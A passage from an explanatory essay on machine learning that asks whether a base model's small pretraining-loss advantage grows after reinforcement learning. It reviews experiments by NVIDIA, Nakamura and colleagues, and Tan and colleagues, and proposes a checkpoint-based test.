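In the first row, the model almost never finds anything to learn from. If only one solution is acceptable and it is 500 tokens long, the loss on that solution has to fall by only 0.009 nats per token to move from the first row to the second. Users would hardly notice the difference between a base model that solves one problem in ten thousand and one that solves one in a hundred, but reinforcement learning could work with the second model and not the first. A small drop in pretraining loss could therefore produce a large gain that appears only after later training.

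To test whether later training widens a better base model's advantage, different base models need to receive identical later training. Two experiments come close to this, and neither found that the advantage widened. In NVIDIA's work on thoughts during pretraining, identical post-training removed most of the better model's lead, but that model had already been trained on reasoning. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, the models with the most experts still did worse at school mathematics after reinforcement learning than those with fewer, but their lower loss had come from extra storage capacity.

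A more direct test would be to take several checkpoints from one pretraining run, give each the same reinforcement learning, and compare their scores on hard problems before and after. The problems would have to be hard enough that the earliest checkpoint almost never solved them, because a weaker base model can catch up on easier ones. When Tan and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen to think, for example, only Llama, the weaker of the two, improved much.
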